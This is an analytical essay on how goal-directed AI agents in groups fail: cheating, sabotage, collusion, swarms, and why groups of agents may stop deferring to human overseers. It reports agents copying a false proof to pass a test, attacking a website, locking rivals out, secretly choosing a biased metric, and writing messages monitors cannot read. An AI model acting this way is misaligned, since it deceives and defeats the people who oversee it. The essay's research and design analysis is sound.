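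DeepMind's agents needed only 27 minutes to finish the remaining problems with the cheat, so even this limit could be too slow. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases. But a simple alarm based on speed might not have caught the cheat, because the agents solved a problem about every 92 seconds before they discovered it and every 48 seconds afterwards, less than twice as fast. A better alarm would allow for the remaining problems probably being harder, which should have made them take longer.

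The library could also have held each accepted proof for an hour before publishing it, and let any three agents suspend a proof until somebody had reviewed it. The delay would slow honest collaboration too, and three dishonest agents could suspend genuine proofs. DeepMind's researchers therefore favour graduated sanctions, along with ways for agents to settle disputes and help make the rules.

Monitoring a channel is useful only while the monitor can understand the messages. The agents on OpenAI's July board often wrote in long strings of abbreviations, which METR found hard to interpret without extensive context. Anderson warns that training agents to communicate within tight limits on tokens and turns may make their messages even harder to read.

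The ten firms cannot keep their agents apart, because the agents have to read and test one another's repairs. But the firms could require every approval to include a record of a test that the harness ran, and post these records on the task board. If the agents agreed to approve repairs without testing them, people could then see that the records were missing, even if nobody found the notes in the code.

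## How the pursuit of goals changes these failures

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face or DeepMind's agents to copy a false proof. The agents chose these steps because they seemed to help with a task. A computer on Gnutella could do nothing comparable, because its program and its owner's settings determined what it shared. This difference is the basis of an argument with four premises:

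1. A conventional node runs fixed code, so it departs from a protocol only through a fault or its owner's choice.
2. An AI agent chooses its actions at run time by whether they advance its task.
3. Some protocols reward extra identities, withheld effort or control over what others know.
4. A capable agent can find and use such openings.

If all four are true, fake identities, free-riding and isolation can begin without an outside attacker and without any operator wanting them. The second point is newer, because selfish operators could always cause these failures by changing their software.

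### Software that already adapted

The contrast with conventional nodes is less sharp than the argument suggests. BitTyrant adjusted its upload rate to each partner at run time, although a programmer had written the rule and a user had chosen to install it. Learning algorithms need even less direction. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms consistently came to charge more than the competitive price, although they did not communicate and nobody had programmed them to keep prices high.

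The larger difference is that a pricing algorithm can only change a price, whereas an agent with a web browser and a command line can open an account, write to a rival or edit a shared file. The effects of an agent's instructions are also hard to foresee. Baronchelli reports that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the pricing result with language-model agents, and that small, harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions altered how far prices rose.

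### Protocols for selfish participants

Protocol designers have long planned for self-interested participants. Aiyer and colleagues introduced the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model in 2005. Altruistic nodes follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it. Rational nodes break it if and only if doing so increases their net benefit. Byzantine nodes may do anything, for any reason.

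The model addresses weaknesses in two older approaches. Ordinary Byzantine fault tolerance counts every departure from the protocol as a fault, so it guarantees nothing if all ten firms gain by skipping checks. A design that assumes every node is selfish can fail if one broken node acts against its own interests. Aiyer and colleagues' protocols work when at most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes are Byzantine and all the others are selfish, so a group of ten can tolerate two Byzantine nodes and a group of eleven can tolerate three.

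The protocols leave members worse off if they break the rules. Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which members store backups of one another's files. If a member signs a promise to store a file and later returns the wrong data, its signed messages prove the misconduct. Silence is harder to punish, because nobody else can tell whether the member ignored a request or never received it. The others therefore refuse to serve a silent member and give extra work to a late one, without waiting for a third party to decide who is at fault.

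Some steps let a node choose between two valid messages, and a selfish node will send the one that takes less work. The protocol removes this incentive by making both take the same amount of work. On the task board, an agent might be able to answer either "tested" with a full record or "unable to test" with no record. Requiring as much work for "unable to test" would remove the incentive to give that answer falsely.

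These guarantees depend on assumptions that suited the intended users, such as 500 students in a dormitory. The assumptions are that a trusted authority controls who joins, each member has one identity, and the designer knows what selfish nodes value. Selfish nodes are also assumed to follow the protocol when breaking it would gain them nothing, and not to collude. Any nodes that do collude count towards the Byzantine limit.

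Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, dropped the assumption that selfish participants act alone. They call a pattern of behaviour a k-resilient equilibrium if no coalition of up to k participants can change its behaviour in a way that benefits any of its members. In symbols, σ is the agreed strategy, C is a coalition of at most k participants, and τ is any other strategy the coalition could adopt. Then, for every member i of C,

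uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ for C, σ for everyone else)

where uᵢ is the payoff that i expects. An ordinary equilibrium is the case k = 1.

The definition requires that no member of the coalition gains, which is stricter than requiring that at least one member doesn't. It therefore covers a coalition in which one participant controls the rest, such as an operator with three of the ten names on the task board. In a 3-resilient equilibrium, the operator would gain nothing by using those names together, but this is no longer guaranteed if the operator can add a fourth.

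Suppose three firms each hold one piece of a password, and all three pieces are needed to reconstruct it. The outcome is worth 10 to each firm if all three learn the password, 16 to a firm that alone learns it, and 0 if nobody does. In a single exchange, a firm that collects the others' pieces and withholds its own gains 6 more than it would by sharing.

In Abraham and colleagues' solution, a trusted mediator deals new pieces in repeated rounds. Only some rounds contain the real password, and no firm can tell which until every firm has sent its piece. If a firm withholds its piece in a round without the real password, the exchange ends and nobody learns the password. When half the rounds are real, withholding is worth 0.5 × 16 = 8 on average, less than the 10 from cooperating. Cooperation is stable as long as the chance of a real round is at most 10/16. The paper also shows how participants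 can do without the mediator.

The designer has to know roughly what the firms value. A firm that secretly valued sole possession at 40 would expect 20 from withholding, so it would withhold. For coalitions smaller than about a third of the group, the paper gives a protocol that works whatever the exact values are, provided nobody would rather not learn the secret. It also extends the results to groups in which up to t participants have unexpected preferences. All the results assume messages arrive in orderly rounds.

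### What language-model agents may lack

A fee or penalty designed for a rational participant works only if the participant's preferences are stable. The converts' preferences changed during DeepMind's experiment, so a designer who measured them at the start would have set the wrong penalty.

The designer also needs to know which actions are possible. A node in the backup service can send, withhold, delay or falsify a few kinds of message. Schroeder de Witt contrasts such rigid interfaces with the free-form communication of modern agents, and argues that game theory only partly captures how these agents respond to one another. An agent may offer a favour outside the protocol or try to influence whoever enforces it. A proof that no listed action is profitable does not rule out profitable actions missing from the list.

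*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and concludes that classical fault tolerance does not apply to language-model agents, because the theory assumes deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed number of faulty participants. This conclusion is too strong, since the 3f + 1 bound allows faulty participants to do anything, including act at random. Determinism does matter when a group looks for faults by comparing the outputs of several copies, because two honest agents can write different but equally good repairs. The assumption of a fixed number of faulty participants is a more serious problem, because an attacker that persuades honest agents can push a group past the number of faults it can tolerate during a single discussion.

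The number of faulty agents also depends on how "faulty" is defined. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but gives a wrong answer through limited ability, because its peers cannot distinguish this from sabotage. By that definition, if 40% of agents get a question wrong, a group of ten would have four faulty members on average, even without an attacker.

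Agents may also miss opportunities that a perfectly rational participant would take. Schroeder de Witt describes a kind of equilibrium, due to Halpern and Pass, in which a strategy's payoff is reduced by the cost of computing it. Suppose an agent could gain $5 by fooling a checker but would spend $8 on model use to find out how. Its best choice is to follow the protocol. If cheaper models reduce the cost of the search to $2, cheating becomes profitable even though the protocol's rules are the same.

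It is uncertain whether current agents weigh costs this way. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) examines how closely they resemble the rational agents that economic designs assume. It warns that if protocol designers ignore this question, whatever the agents already do will become standard practice. The agents in Berdoz and colleagues' number game fit the BAR categories poorly, because they often failed to agree even when none of them had a reason to disagree.

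### Goals and literal instructions

An agent can do damage by pursuing a result too aggressively or by reading an instruction too literally. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy shoes, which has unstated limits on size, price and delivery time. An agent that ignored these limits would follow the words of the request but not serve its purpose.

Both kinds of agent choose actions to advance an objective, so both satisfy the second premise, which does not require hidden or lasting aims. The distinction still matters for the remedy. An instruction to stop if someone else is already working on the program should be enough for a literal agent, but an agent set on the result might look for a reason why the instruction did not apply.

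The evidence partly supports seeing the agents as goal-seekers and partly as literal followers of instructions. Some of DeepMind's agents cheated despite an explicit instruction not to, so better wording would not have stopped all of them. But others running the same model refused to cheat, so either label would misdescribe many of the model's copies.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic tested what happens when agents can't all complete their tasks. In each run, it told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs per model.

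Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and disguised what they were doing, using increasingly aggressive methods. The conflict arose because their three ordinary tasks happened to be incompatible. No outsider had attacked the agents, and their instructions did not mention rivals.

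Some runs ended with one agent locking the others out, some with all but one giving up, and others with all three agreeing on a truce. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most of the runs that settled did so within two hours.

Agents that made peace had recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. In many of these runs, they apologised in notes attached to their code, removed what they had planted and asked for a person to decide. Agents pursuing goals in this experiment both invented new forms of sabotage and negotiated, whereas two ordinary scripts with incompatible targets would at most overwrite each other indefinitely.

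Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness is separate from other capabilities. The final results alone would suggest that the two are linked, since a very capable model also had the highest rate of truces, and a handful of models from one developer can't show that they are unrelated. But agents running Mythos models often locked out their rivals before they resolved the conflict, and some later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. This sequence shows that a more capable agent can use force effectively before it cooperates, and an operator with a live service might suffer serious losses in the meantime.

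A truce is also not always what the operators wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself in its reasoning not to look as if it was picking a metric to suit itself. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This settled the conflict, but no user had approved the arrangement. Asking a person to decide would have taken longer but left the choice with the people whose work was at stake.

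All three agents in each run used the same model, so the truce rate among agents from different developers could be much lower.

### From an opening to a failure

Some protocols clearly reward the failures in the third premise. A bidder with two names can win two server hours without paying, and an agent in a public goods game gains by withholding its contribution. But the reward matters only if it helps with the agent's task. An agent told to repair one fault has little use for five highly rated names, while one told to earn as much as possible from the task board has good reason to acquire them.

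The DeepMind and OpenAI cases show that agents can find weaknesses to exploit. It is less clear whether they will invent identities or isolate their peers on their own initiative. Anderson reports that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using GitHub accounts that other agents had created, but using a spare account falls far short of posing as several voters. In the migration experiment, agents excluded rivals from a shared machine, which stopped the rivals' work but did not control what they believed.

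The table compares how the failures work with each kind of participant. "Observed" means an experiment or a working system has shown the behaviour, and "inferred" means it follows from theory or related cases.

| Failure | Question | Node with fixed code | Goal-directed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake identities | Who starts it? | An owner who runs many nodes, as on Tor (observed) | An operator, or an agent that finds extra names useful (inferred) |
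| | How does it adapt? | The owner changes the software or obtains new addresses (inferred) | The agent varies its names, timing and writing style as it works (inferred) |
| | What deters it? | A cost for each name (inferred) | A limit on each operator's influence, however many agents it runs (inferred) |
| | What can repair it? | Removing the false names and counting again (inferred) | Intervention by the platform, as on Moltbook (observed) |
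| Free-riding | Who starts it? | A user who shares nothing, as on Gnutella (observed) | The agent, when some steps pay badly (observed) |
| | How does it adapt? | By a rule its programmer wrote, as in BitTyrant (observed) | By meeting a requirement with worthless work (inferred) |
| | What deters it? | Partners that upload only in return for uploads (observed) | A record of conduct under a fixed name (observed) |
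| | What can repair it? | A few generous nodes that make up the shortfall (observed) | More even pay and a clearer instruction (observed) |
| Isolation | Who starts it? | An outside attacker, as in the IPFS tests (observed) | An outside attacker, or a peer that gains by controlling what another learns (inferred) |
| | How does it adapt? | The attacker exploits the rule by which the victim ranks contacts (observed) | The attacker also tailors its messages to the victim (inferred) |
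| | What deters it? | Software changes that make the attack more expensive (observed) | Contacts from several unrelated sources (inferred) |
| | What can repair it? | Restoring honest links (inferred) | Restoring honest links and removing stored falsehoods (inferred) |

Eight of the twelve entries for fixed code are based on observation, compared with four for agents. Three of those four concern free-riding, and their evidence comes from small experiments that gave agents a reason to consider their own reward. The argument therefore has the most support for free-riding and is still largely a prediction for fake identities and isolation.

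Deterrence also works differently when the agent, rather than its owner, chooses the misconduct. A fine deters a selfish owner from running modified software. When the owner never wanted the misconduct, a fine works only if the owner can find the cause and change the agent's instructions, tools or model. The owner might do this badly even with a strong incentive.

### Whether swarms become more ambitious

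Anderson also predicts that groups that form without permission, which he calls rogue swarms, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. An ambitious goal here is one that takes more computing power, intelligence or access than a single agent is likely to have. He bases his argument loosely on a post by Hu and Mallen about the risk of swarms taking control indirectly.

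He describes three ways this could happen. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to get stuck and look for help, so they are more likely to start a swarm. Within a swarm, an agent that acquires an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others to it. And when people or accidents break up swarms, the swarms with persistent goals are the most likely to survive.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious goals, and 80 of them get stuck. Of the 9,900 with ordinary goals, 990 (10%) get stuck. If every stuck agent looks for help, about 7% of the agents looking for help have ambitious goals, compared with 1% of all agents. If better models reduce the ordinary agents' failure rate to 1%, only 99 of them get stuck, and the share with ambitious goals among agents looking for help rises to about 45%.

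This supports Anderson's claim that the effect would grow with capability. But 80 ambitious agents look for help in both cases. The average swarm becomes more ambitious because most ordinary swarms no longer form, so the total danger doesn't necessarily increase. Agents can also get stuck on ordinary goals, as OpenAI's did when their only goal was to pass a test.

The argument about recruitment has a similar weakness, because an agent that approaches more peers may still recruit fewer. An agent with an ambitious goal might approach ten peers and persuade 2% of them, averaging 0.2 recruits, while one with a modest goal might approach two and persuade 30%, averaging 0.6. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more readily after accounting for the number of attempts. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face kept its original, unambitious aim throughout.

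Selection requires something to carry a goal from one swarm to the next. The return of OpenAI's message board is weak evidence that this happens, since an agent seems to have come up with the idea independently. Training data could carry goals over, since accounts of the incident will probably reach future models and some OpenAI models were exposed to the swarm during training, but Anderson doesn't expect a large effect. His inference from persistent goals to ambitious ones is also questionable, because an agent can pursue a small goal very persistently.

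Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues' finding that organisations of AI agents often behave less ethically than the same model does alone. This is a reason to test groups as well as individual agents. It doesn't show that agents' goals become more ambitious in a group, because that would require measuring their goals before and after they join.

### Whether correctable agents make a correctable group

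An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people stop or change it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from being submissive, which means following any instruction, even a malicious one. The OpenAI agent that treated a peer's "GO" as permission was submissive in this sense.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains why an agent might choose to be correctable. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks a repair has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person will stop a harmful repair. The agent defers because it knows its estimate may be wrong.

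The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person decides correctly only 55% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.5, so the agent does better by acting. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* shows that, in a related model of agents that learn what people want, deference can also fail if the game is repeated or if asking reduces the payoff. In the repair example, the agent would stop asking a perfect judge if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.

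Other agents can weaken deference further. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, call a group correctable if it is an equilibrium for every agent to wait and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather act or switch off than wait. They show that a group can fail this test even if each of its agents would wait when alone.

In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, they share the budget, so the total profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each cell in the table gives agent 1's expected profit, followed by agent 2's.

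| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 switches off, agent 1 prefers waiting to acting, by 0.49 to 0.48. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, by 0.41 to 0.39. Agent 2 then prefers to act as well, by 0.10 to 0.03. In the only equilibrium where neither agent randomises, both launch their campaigns without asking, because an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign.

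The margins are small, but the failure does not depend on these exact beliefs. In this setting, an agent alone defers when the profit it expects is between −0.5 and 0.5. When the other agent acts, the decision depends on how much the agent's own campaign would change the total. Under the paper's formula, applied to a range of beliefs, both agents acting is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn some amount above 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. Agents with expectations between 0.3 and 0.5 would therefore defer if alone but could both act when together.

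Correctability carries over to a group of any size when the agents' results add up. Whatever agent 2 does adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it can't change which one is best. Repairs to unrelated parts of the accounting program come close to this. But even a small interaction can stop correctability from carrying over. If running two campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.40 from its own campaign would instead expect 0.55, and would act without asking.

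The model allows no communication, although communication could help. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat. Each system receives 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. Waiting is better for each system if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait. A credible promise to wait could therefore keep both under human control, but an agent might also lie about its intentions.

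Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found conditions under which an agent facing an adversary still asks a person for guidance. The agent was typically more likely to ask when it was less certain which game it was playing, but it never asked a person who always chose the worse option. The presence of other agents therefore doesn't always remove the reason to defer to a person.

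*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proposes a form of deference that does not depend on uncertainty. Its agents rank obedience and keeping the off switch available above success at the task, so no expected profit could justify acting without approval. Agents in a group should each wait for approval whatever the others do, though the proofs require the developer to measure obedience and the other values accurately. Anderson warns that training may make agents less deferential, because those that learn to resist exploitation by their peers may also resist changes to their current goals more strongly.

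Agrawal and colleagues' result is mathematical, and language-model agents may not compare payoffs in this way. Researchers could test it by giving an agent a campaign and an approval button, first alone and then alongside a second agent with a conflicting view. The theory would be supported if the agent launched without approval more often when the second agent was present, especially if the difference disappeared when the two campaigns did not share a budget.

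The ten maintenance agents could be hard to stop even if none of them resisted, because each obeys only its own firm. If each firm independently has a 90% chance of responding to an alarm within an hour, the chance that all ten agents stop in time is about 35%. The firms could agree that a signed request from any one firm suspends all the agents, but a dishonest firm could then halt the work whenever it liked.
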